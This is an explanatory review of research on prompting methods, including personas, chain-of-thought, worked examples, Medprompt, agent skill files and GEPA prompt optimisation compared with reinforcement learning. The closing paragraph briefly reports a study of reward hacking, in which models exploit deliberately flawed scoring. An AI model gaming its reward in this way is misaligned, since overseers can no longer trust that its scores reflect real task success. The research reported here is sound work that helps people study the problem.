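All 20 models in that study were of the older kind, but Hu and colleagues tested two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Every persona, even one from an unrelated field, raised both models' MT-Bench scores in reasoning, coding and science. The models seem to have reasoned more because of the extra text, not the expertise it described. On MMLU, however, expert personas lowered both models' scores, one of them from 52.6% to 34.4%.

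### Step-by-step instructions

It is clearer why asking a model to work step by step can help. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little before giving an immediate answer to a long problem. If the model writes out the steps, it can do more computation and use each result in the next step. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, finds that chains of thought help most with logic and symbol manipulation. They often add almost nothing on tests that mainly require knowledge, such as MMLU.

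The benefit of asking for step-by-step reasoning also depends on whether the model would have written out its steps anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral was trained for multi-step mathematics, Qwen2.5 was a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama-3.1 had no special training of this kind. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score by 14 points, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The other two gained only 2.3 points each, because they already wrote out their steps.

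Many models reason even when the prompt tells them not to, which makes the published gains from chain-of-thought prompting hard to interpret. Measuring those gains requires a baseline answer given without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent reasoning in the baseline. When they told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

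Models may reason even when asked for a direct answer, which can greatly reduce the measured gain from a chain of thought. The most accurate of the 36 models tested gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought when the comparison prompt only requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when a direct answer was forced. The 13.3-point difference came from reasoning that slipped into the "direct" answers. A small measured gain may therefore mean that reasoning does not help, or that the model was reasoning in both conditions.

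Many reasoning models let users turn their thinking off, but in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), six models still wrote out inferences with it off, especially when the question was open-ended. An ordinary step-by-step instruction brought back more of the reasoning. According to Ariel and colleagues, flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off. The instruction is mostly redundant for those models because they reason anyway.

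A user can still influence how long a model reasons. In a 2024 study, Nori and colleagues gave o1-preview the same medical questions with two different prompts. One described an emergency and asked for the fastest possible answer, while the other told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second prompt produced more hidden reasoning and generally better scores. OpenAI advises against telling o1 to think step by step, but asking for more effort is different from prescribing the steps.

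More reasoning is not always worth the extra tokens. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested ten models on classifying texts, for example by news topic or as sarcastic or sincere. On large models, a chain of thought typically improved results by 1 to 3%. Some of the more elaborate schemes used 10 to 100 times as many tokens for little further gain, and schemes that explored many branches of reasoning often did worse than asking for the answer directly.

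### Worked examples can get in the way

Solved examples have lost more of their value than step-by-step instructions have. Pushkin and colleagues compared examples written by people with examples that each model had written for itself. The table gives the best GSM8K score for each kind of prompt, using between 1 and 16 examples where there were any:

| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | The model's own examples |
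|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |

The human-written examples worked about as well as the step-by-step instruction for Llama, but they lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model that it should reason, but they also lead it to copy someone else's style and layout. A model that already reasons well doesn't need the guidance but is still distracted. The better results with the models' own examples fit this account, as does Medprompt's success with reasoning that GPT-4 had written itself.

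None of the three is a reasoning model in the full sense. The first strong evidence on reasoning models came from medicine, when Nori and colleagues repeated their Medprompt experiments on o1-preview. Without any examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Adding five examples lowered its score. Across all the medical tests, examples made little difference or lowered scores, while describing the task in more detail helped slightly.

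The two systems have different underlying models, so the 5.8-point lead can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. On the clinical knowledge questions from MMLU, o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4 with Medprompt (93.6% against 95.8%, a difference of about six questions). The result for examples is more informative, because it compares o1-preview with itself.

Later work found larger losses in mathematics. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models solved problems with long reasoning, chosen for their relevance to the question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%.

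An unfamiliar style cannot be the whole explanation, because some of these models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output and the examples contained reasoning in the same style. Another possible explanation is that a model shown a long solution to a similar problem follows its steps even where they do not apply.

Examples do not hurt every model, and reasoning training does not by itself predict how much they will hurt. *Absurd World* (2026) tests whether models can still reason about everyday situations when the rules are changed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, stayed at 97% or above with examples, while some other older models did far worse than DeepSeek-R1.

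### One prompt, opposite effects on clinical decisions

The same prompting method can help with one part of a specialist's work and harm another. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) divided each of 36 patient cases from a medical manual into the sequence of decisions a doctor would make. At each stage, they gave the model the patient's details and the correct answers to the earlier stages, and it chose from a list of options. They drew solved examples from about 30% of the cases and tested Medprompt on the rest.

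When the prompt included examples similar to the case, GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved at choosing tests, by 17.9 and 13.5 points. All three models had scored lowest on that task without examples.

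Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that long prompts with several examples can distract a model from the patient's case, while a model that is weak at the task benefits from the added structure. They tested Medprompt as a whole, including its written reasoning and its vote over shuffled answer options, so their experiment cannot show that the examples were responsible. Replacing similar examples with random ones did not consistently worsen the results.

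The scoring also makes the drops harder to interpret. It measures the share of correct options that the model selected, with no deduction for wrong ones, so selecting more options can't lower the score. GPT-4o's score could have dropped partly because it selected fewer conditions. With at most about 25 test cases for each decision, few differences were statistically significant. The researchers also turned off Gemini's thinking, so the study didn't test how reasoning models would respond.

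### Examples for formats and conventions

Examples still help when they contain information that the model could not work out from the question. For instance, a customer's review doesn't determine exactly where four stars end and five begin, so a model has to learn where these particular customers drew the line. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the reasoning model on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels, and it was right 76.8% of the time with no examples and 91.3% with 30. A laboratory's way of naming samples and a journal's house style are also conventions, and a few examples may convey them more easily than a description.

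When a convention is short enough to state, though, an instruction may work as well as more worked examples. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs followed by the answer, and one of the scoring programs used by Pushkin and colleagues looked for that pattern. Qwen scored 3.0% with one solved example in the prompt, 52.8% with four and 81.1% with 16, as it picked up the layout. One example plus an explicit instruction about the answer format gave 83.3%.

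Qwen could already do the mathematics. The prompt that had scored 3.0% scored 86.9% when it instead asked for the final answer as a number. If the evaluation had used only the hash signs, the additional examples would have seemed to improve Qwen's reasoning enormously.

### Voting still works, at a price

Ensembling, which takes a vote across several runs, is the part of Medprompt that remains most useful with reasoning models. Nori and colleagues found that it improved o1-preview's results on every medical test they tried. Reasoning models still make mistakes that vary from run to run, and voting cancels some of them without telling the model how to reason.

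Small gains in accuracy can multiply the cost. At October 2024 prices, GPT-4o with a few examples answered all 1,273 MedQA questions for about $5 and got 88% right. Medprompt raised GPT-4o to 92% for about $50, and a vote over five runs of o1-preview reached 96% for about $500. Each four-point gain added about 51 correct answers, at an extra cost of roughly 90 cents per answer for the first gain and almost $9 for the second. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix by prompting, because some MedQA questions have wrong answer keys or missing information.

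<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out Wharton's Prompting Science Report 4 and the Knowledge at Wharton article about it, although the brief asks for the report. The researcher's tool refused the report's arXiv copy as "not to be used", and the researcher left it to you to judge whether that also covers the Wharton pages. If they may be used, the report's results belong under "Personas change style more than accuracy". Wharton's chain-of-thought report is missing because the tool refused it and the researcher did not read it. -->

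## How much does written expert know-how add?

A few worked examples can show a model a laboratory's conventions. Specialists know many more such rules, including which method suits which data, which file to trust, and what to check before handing in a result. They can write these rules down as a skill, a folder of procedures that an agent opens while it works. Several research groups have run the same agents with and without skills to see how much the skills add.

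### What a skill contains

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which gives a name and a short description, then instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run and reference files for it to consult. Most skills are small. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that 60% consisted of SKILL.md alone. The median SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

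One task in their benchmark gives an agent streamflow records from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and asks which river stations are at risk of flooding. Hydrologists describe floods by their return period: a 100-year flood is a flow that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year. A skill for this kind of work might look like the following invented sketch:

```
---
name: flood-frequency
description: Estimate flood return periods from river-gauge
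  records. Use for flood risk or extreme streamflow.
---
1. Find the highest flow in each year of the record.
2. Take base-10 logarithms of these peaks. Compute their mean,
   standard deviation and skew.
3. Fit a Log-Pearson Type III distribution. Do not fit a normal
   curve to the raw flows.
4. Run scripts/flood_level.py with the three statistics and the
   return period.
5. If a station has fewer than 10 yearly peaks, report that the
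   record is too short.
For column names and missing-value codes, see
references/gauge_files.md.
```

As with any skill, the agent sees only the name and description until it decides to open the rest.

The choice of distribution in step 3 affects the answer because it takes account of skew. The flood level for a given return period is

log₁₀(level) = mean + K × standard deviation

where K depends on the return period and the skew. Suppose that the logarithms of a river's yearly peaks have a mean of 3.0, a standard deviation of 0.25 and a skew of 0.5. For a 100-year flood, K is then 2.69, and the level is about 4,700 cubic feet per second. An agent that ignored the skew would use K = 2.33 and get about 3,800, so it would wrongly class a flow of 4,200 as a 100-year flood.

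The description needs as much care as the instructions, because an agent reads the instructions only if the description leads it to open the skill. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning task in which agents failed every time despite having a correct skill. They kept writing the plan by hand, in a format that the checking software rejected. After a rewrite of the description alone, the agents opened the skill and succeeded in all five runs. However, the new description named the benchmark task itself, which a skill for general use could not do.

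### The same agents with and without skills

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure what skills contribute. They selected 87 tasks in eight domains from 400 submitted by 142 contributors. They estimate that a specialist would need one to four hours for most tasks and longer for 28. Each task has a reference solution and automatic checks, so no person or model has to judge the answer.

They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each on every task three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. Every run started in a fresh copy of the same environment, and the two conditions differed only in whether the skills were provided.

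A skill that contained the answer would ruin the comparison, so contributors had to write skills for a class of problems, independently of the benchmark. Automatic checks rejected skills that included a task's file names, special constants, expected outputs or exact solution commands, and human reviewers then checked the remaining skills. The task instructions never mentioned which skill to use.

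In the latest version of the benchmark, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Other papers quote an earlier version. For example, *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the gain as 16.2 points.

All 18 combinations improved with skills, but by very different amounts. In the OpenHands harness, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. Strong models gained too, with GPT-5.5 rising from 46.8% to 66.5% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Skills could also make up for a weaker model, as MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the 32.7% that GLM 5.1 solved without them.

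The average probably overstates what skills would add to ordinary work. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark favours tasks that need written know-how. They also picked good skills, which average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### Gains by domain

A gain of 10 points means more to an agent that starts at 80% than to one that starts at 20%, because the first has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, the share of the remaining failures that skills remove:

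g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, this is (66.5 − 46.8) / (100 − 46.8) = 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%. The average over all 18 combinations is 25.5%. In the table, the last column applies the formula to the average scores in each domain:

| Domain | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
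| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
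| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Natural science stands out on both measures, and skills removed half of the failures there. Finance gained more points than mathematics, but the normalised gains are the same because agents started much lower in finance. With only 5 to 16 tasks per domain, one or two unusual tasks can shift these averages considerably.

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where training data contains little about the procedures, and least in fields such as programming, which the data covers at length. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much training data there was for each domain.

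In the flood task, one of 54 runs succeeded without skills and 37 did with them. Agents without skills used simple thresholds or the wrong distribution, while the skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution and the exact Python functions. In another task, about hedge funds' holdings, no run succeeded without skills and 37 of 54 did with them. That skill described where US regulators publish the funds' quarterly filings, how the files are laid out and how to compare one quarter with the next.

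Some of this know-how isn't expertise in the usual sense. In the ten skills with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found working scripts and notes on awkward data sources, but also details of the file formats that the checks required. An agent that understands the science may still fail because it doesn't know such a detail.

### Short skills and harmful ones

Gains were largest with short and medium-length documentation. Tasks with short skills gained 19.0 points, those with medium-length skills 21.5, those with detailed ones 14.5, and those with the most exhaustive documentation 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills also gained more (18 to 19 points) than those with four or more (10.1 points).

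Li and colleagues conclude that skills should be focused. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because it compares short skills on some tasks with long skills on others. Only five tasks had exhaustive documentation, and skills may have helped less on those tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

Skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some cases, the skill led agents to use a heavy optimisation procedure when a simpler one would have worked. In others, it replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken on its own, or relied on software that the agent could not debug. Li and colleagues propose that skill writers state when a procedure does not apply and include a simpler alternative. But the largest drop was only 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, which could easily be chance.

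### Finding the right skill

Agents in SkillsBench did not always open the skills they were given, even though each task came with skills already chosen to suit it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a task's skills in 90% of runs in Google's own harness but in only 54% of runs in OpenHands. Its pass rate with skills was 60.8% in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands.

A company's agent may have dozens of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to its current task. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *SkillBuffBench* that results with hand-picked skills are an upper bound on what users can expect. Their benchmark compares hand-picked skills with a whole library, but they have not yet published results.

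*Skill-Use* (2026) measured whether agents could recognise a relevant skill from its description, follow its procedure and avoid the operations it forbids. Across 177 tasks and eight models, the best combination of model and harness scored only 0.613 on the combined measure.

However, choosing the wrong skill does not always matter. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100. The intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used, yet the agents' success rate remained stable. Related skills often contained useful steps too.

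### Can models write the know-how themselves?

If a model already knows the right procedure, writing it down first might help. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. An agent read the task and wrote a skill for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Model and harness | No skills | Model's own skills | Human-written skills |
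|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The skills that the models wrote themselves lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, partly because some of the content was wrong. In a task about a 3D scan, one agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script that converted them. The next agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The maintainers later changed the check to accept millimetres as well, which makes this example somewhat weaker evidence.

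Other problems were unrelated to what the models knew. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skill. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether models can write good procedures. Part of the drop also remains unexplained, because an unopened skill should leave the score roughly unchanged.

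Two studies avoided this difficulty by putting the skill's text directly into the prompt, but their results conflict. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on 56 data science tasks and found no significant gain from model-written skills. A control text of the same length did about as well as the full skill.

In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) compared handcrafted and model-written skills on 382 workplace tasks. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. On the data science tasks, the model-written skills beat the handcrafted ones for 11 of 13 models. GPT-5.4, for example, completed 42.0% of these tasks with no skill, 47.0% with handcrafted skills and 55.0% with model-written ones.

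Across all roles, though, skills of either kind added only 2.8 points on average, even counting only the better kind for each model. The gain may be small because the agents lacked tools, and an agent that cannot run scripts gets less out of a procedure. People had also chosen the skills for each task, while the study that found no gain used one general skill for each family of tasks. Model-written procedures may work better when a person has already matched them to the task.

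### Revising skills against feedback

Human authors rarely get a procedure right the first time either. They watch somebody use it, see where that person goes wrong and correct the text. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, automated this process. An agent starts with a generic skill that contains no specialist advice, and then repeats these steps:

1. It has another agent attempt a training task with the current skill.
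2. It reads the record of the attempt to find out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two revised skills, each with a prediction of what the change will fix.
4. It has the revised skills tested and asks a separate reviewer, which has not seen its reasoning, to accept or reject each one.
5. It chooses the skill to continue from, or stops. It may write at most four revisions for each task.

The instructions for this process are also a skill, which the agent had earlier improved in the same way. Without that improvement, the final pass rate fell from 60.7% to 55.9%.

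Tao and colleagues tested the method on 83 SkillsBench tasks using GPT-6 Luna, a newer model than those in the original study. The model solved 45.5% of the tasks without skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills from Skill∞. With skills it wrote itself without feedback, it solved 42.9%, a much smaller drop than Li and colleagues had found.

| Domain | Tasks | No skill | Human-written | Skill∞ |
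|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

Skill∞'s overall lead of 4.3 points shrinks to about 1.3 points when five mathematics tasks are excluded. In natural science, finance and cybersecurity, human-written skills did better than Skill∞ by 10 to 17 points. Of the three, only natural science showed an improvement from using Skill∞ over having no skill. Much of the know-how in these fields consists of conventions that an agent may not discover by trial and error.

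Skill∞ also had an advantage over the human authors in this comparison. Its training tasks, which came from Zhang and colleagues, included a variant of each test task with new data and file names but the same kind of output and checks. For these variants, the agent could read the record of each attempt, the results of the checks, the source code of the checks and the reference solutions. The human authors had to write for a whole class of problems, without reference to the benchmark.

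The test tasks used new data, so Skill∞ could not succeed by copying answers from the variants. It had to extract a procedure that still worked when the details changed. Learning from variants does not always produce such a procedure. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which also learns from practice variants, produced a skill for filling in forms after practising on a medical questionnaire. One of the skill's rules was to leave fields empty if the description didn't mention them. The test was a court form on which some boxes needed a "no" by default. The agent succeeded in all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with one.

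### Whose expertise is it?

All of these methods count as prompting because none of them changes the model's weights. The expertise they supply may or may not have been in the model already, and this can differ between two lines of the same skill.

Log-Pearson Type III is a standard method in hydrology, so it was very probably in the models' training data. Yet 53 of 54 runs failed without the skill. The hydrologist who wrote the skill may have added no new facts, only the judgement that this method was the right one for the task. By contrast, a note explaining a laboratory's private codes for missing data would add facts that a model could not work out by reasoning. SkillsBench cannot show how much of its 16.6-point gain came from each kind of help. Finding out would require testing the models on each skill's contents before they read it.

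Jiang, Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that skills mostly guide action. They compared records of runs with and without skills and classified what the skill had done. In 65.7% of cases, the skill kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and in only 4.5% it supplied a missing fact. But they had made these skills from agents' earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the skills probably contained few facts that the agents could not find for themselves. Skills written by specialists could supply missing facts much more often.

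With Skill∞, the human contribution is harder to see. In one of its successes, a task that required exporting the parts of a 3D scene to separate files, the starting skill failed every test run and the revised one passed all five. The decisive rule was that each piece belongs to the nearest named group above it in the scene. The agent's notes show that it took this rule from the program that generated the training task's correct answers. No specialist wrote the skill, but somebody had to define a correct export before the agent could learn what one was.

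Medprompt depended on people in a similar way, because it needed an answer key to filter GPT-4's reasoning. Skill∞ needs considerably more, since it requires both a practice version of the task and a program that can reliably check the result. A team that has both can have a skill written using a few million tokens, but if only an experienced colleague can judge the results, the team would still have to ask that colleague to write the procedure down.

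## Can a prompt learned from data replace training on that data?

Instead of asking a specialist to write a procedure, a team with a few hundred solved cases can put the cases into the prompt as examples, use software to search for instructions that work well on them, or train the model's weights on them. With a small dataset, prompting usually works better than training, but long training runs can surpass it.

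### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, was the first systematic study of many-shot prompting. According to *AdapShot* (2026), the researchers found substantial gains from hundreds of examples and also looked for ways to reduce the need for human-written solutions. In one variant the model wrote the solutions itself, and in another the prompt listed only the questions.

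*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared the method with fine-tuning. Most tasks involved sorting short texts into categories, such as assigning a bank customer's question to one of 77 topics. With a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average.

When examples were scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. On most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, usually gave the best results, but only with far more examples than would fit in a prompt. It also reduces the compute needed for each later answer, because the model no longer has to process a thousand examples every time.

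The model seems to work mainly by finding the examples that resemble the new question and copying their labels, without needing to derive a general rule from the whole set. When Bertsch and colleagues let the model read each example only alongside its neighbours, accuracy hardly changed.

Translation into rare languages shows how the methods compare when data is short. Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, had 1,012 translated sentences for each language. They either fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 27B on these with LoRA or retrieved the most relevant ones for each prompt. The table gives scores for English into Efik, a Nigerian language, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation:

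| Model | No examples | 25 examples | 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 19.8 | 28.4 | 29.3 |
| Gemma fine-tuned on 1,012 sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

The original model with 25 retrieved examples in its prompt beat the fine-tuned model with none. Both methods used the same data, since the retrieval software chose from all 1,012 sentences. Combining them worked best, but fine-tuning added less than a point once the prompt contained 250 examples. The choice of model mattered more than either method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with only five examples.

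Adding more examples to a prompt can reduce performance. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. It also reports that prompting performance dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

Reasoning tasks are different. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put up to 128 solved problems with written reasoning into the prompt. Models without reasoning training gave unstable results that often got worse as examples were added, while reasoning models improved. Qwen3-14B, for instance, went from 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and wrote 24% less reasoning of its own. The comparison is between a moderate number of examples and a large one, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that one to three examples can hurt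 a reasoning model.

Choosing the most similar problems as examples made results worse in these tests, although it had helped with classifying texts. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so the most similar example may show the wrong one. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method of prompt optimisation whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It works as follows:

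1. The software divides the solved cases into a training set and a validation set, and scores a simple starting prompt on every validation case.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on three training cases.
3. It records the full trace of each attempt, including the model's reasoning and any tool calls, along with the score. Where possible it adds a written comment, such as a compiler's error message.
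4. A language model reads the traces and comments, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. The software runs the new prompt on the same three cases and discards it if the average score has not improved.
6. If the score has improved, the software tests the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
7. It returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget of rollouts, then delivers the prompt with the highest average validation score.

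The obvious choice in step 2 would be the prompt with the best average so far. GEPA instead chooses among prompts that have the best score on at least one validation case. Suppose that the pool contains three prompts with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.7** |

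GEPA picks A for revision with a probability of two-thirds, because A leads on two cases, and B with a probability of one-third, because B leads on one. B has the worst average, but something in it solves case 3, and a revision might keep that while fixing the rest. C has the best average, so a search that always chose by average would keep revising it. GEPA does not revise C, because C leads on no case, but it would still return C at the end if it found nothing better.

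On four tasks, this rule raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

Many systems use several prompts, for example one to write search queries and another to summarise the results. GEPA revises one prompt at a time. An optional merge step combines two candidates in which different prompts have improved. Merging raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by about a point but lowered Qwen's by more than two.

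One system answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. Its starting prompt for the second search only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA turned this into a page of the kind of advice an experienced researcher might give a new assistant. The new prompt told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary covered the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

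### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and each attempt i gets an advantage based on its score r:

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 3 of 12 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 12 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GEPA can still learn from such failures because it examines how each attempt failed.

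The other main rival was MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser. It generates sets of candidate instructions and solved examples, then uses a statistical search to find the best combination. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
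| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from another model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

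Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The search continued to 3,593 rollouts because nobody could know earlier that it wouldn't find a better one. Counting full budgets, GEPA still used about six times fewer rollouts on average.

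The GEPA paper also reports a lead of more than 10% over MIPROv2. The lead exceeds 10 points on some tasks, but it averages 7.0 points with Qwen and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights the team could not train with GRPO, cost $86. Unlike trained weights, the prompts can be moved between models. Those GEPA developed for Qwen raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

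### Was the training given a fair chance?

GRPO's results raise doubts about the comparison. After 24,000 rollouts it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so the training had barely worked on those tasks. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects using GRPO typically use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In their own experiments, they ran 500 steps of 48 rollouts each, and the software accumulated 20 steps before each update. If those settings are taken literally, the weights changed only about 25 times.

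The main runs used LoRA, which might also have limited GRPO's performance. To check, the team repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning on a version of HoVer and found a similar gap. They ran this check on only one task, and all the GRPO results come from a single small model.

GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA received written comments listing the documents that the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that such comparisons mix up what a method can make a model do, how efficiently the method achieves this, and what the feedback contains. GEPA's lead may be partly due to the written comments, which would not be available for every specialist task.

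A later study by a team that included GEPA's first author found that longer training reversed the order. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, which asks what a program will output, and on a harder version of HoVer:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
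| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Both in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Reinforcement learning beat GEPA by about 10 points on both tasks. The CodeIO result came after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts, or about 280,000 in total, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the original comparison. The reinforcement learning method and the tasks also differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of more training, but it is good evidence that GEPA's early lead need not last.

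In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found a similar trade-off with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. On three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times more calls to the model than GEPA. But on two of the three, no prompt fully matched the trained model's score.

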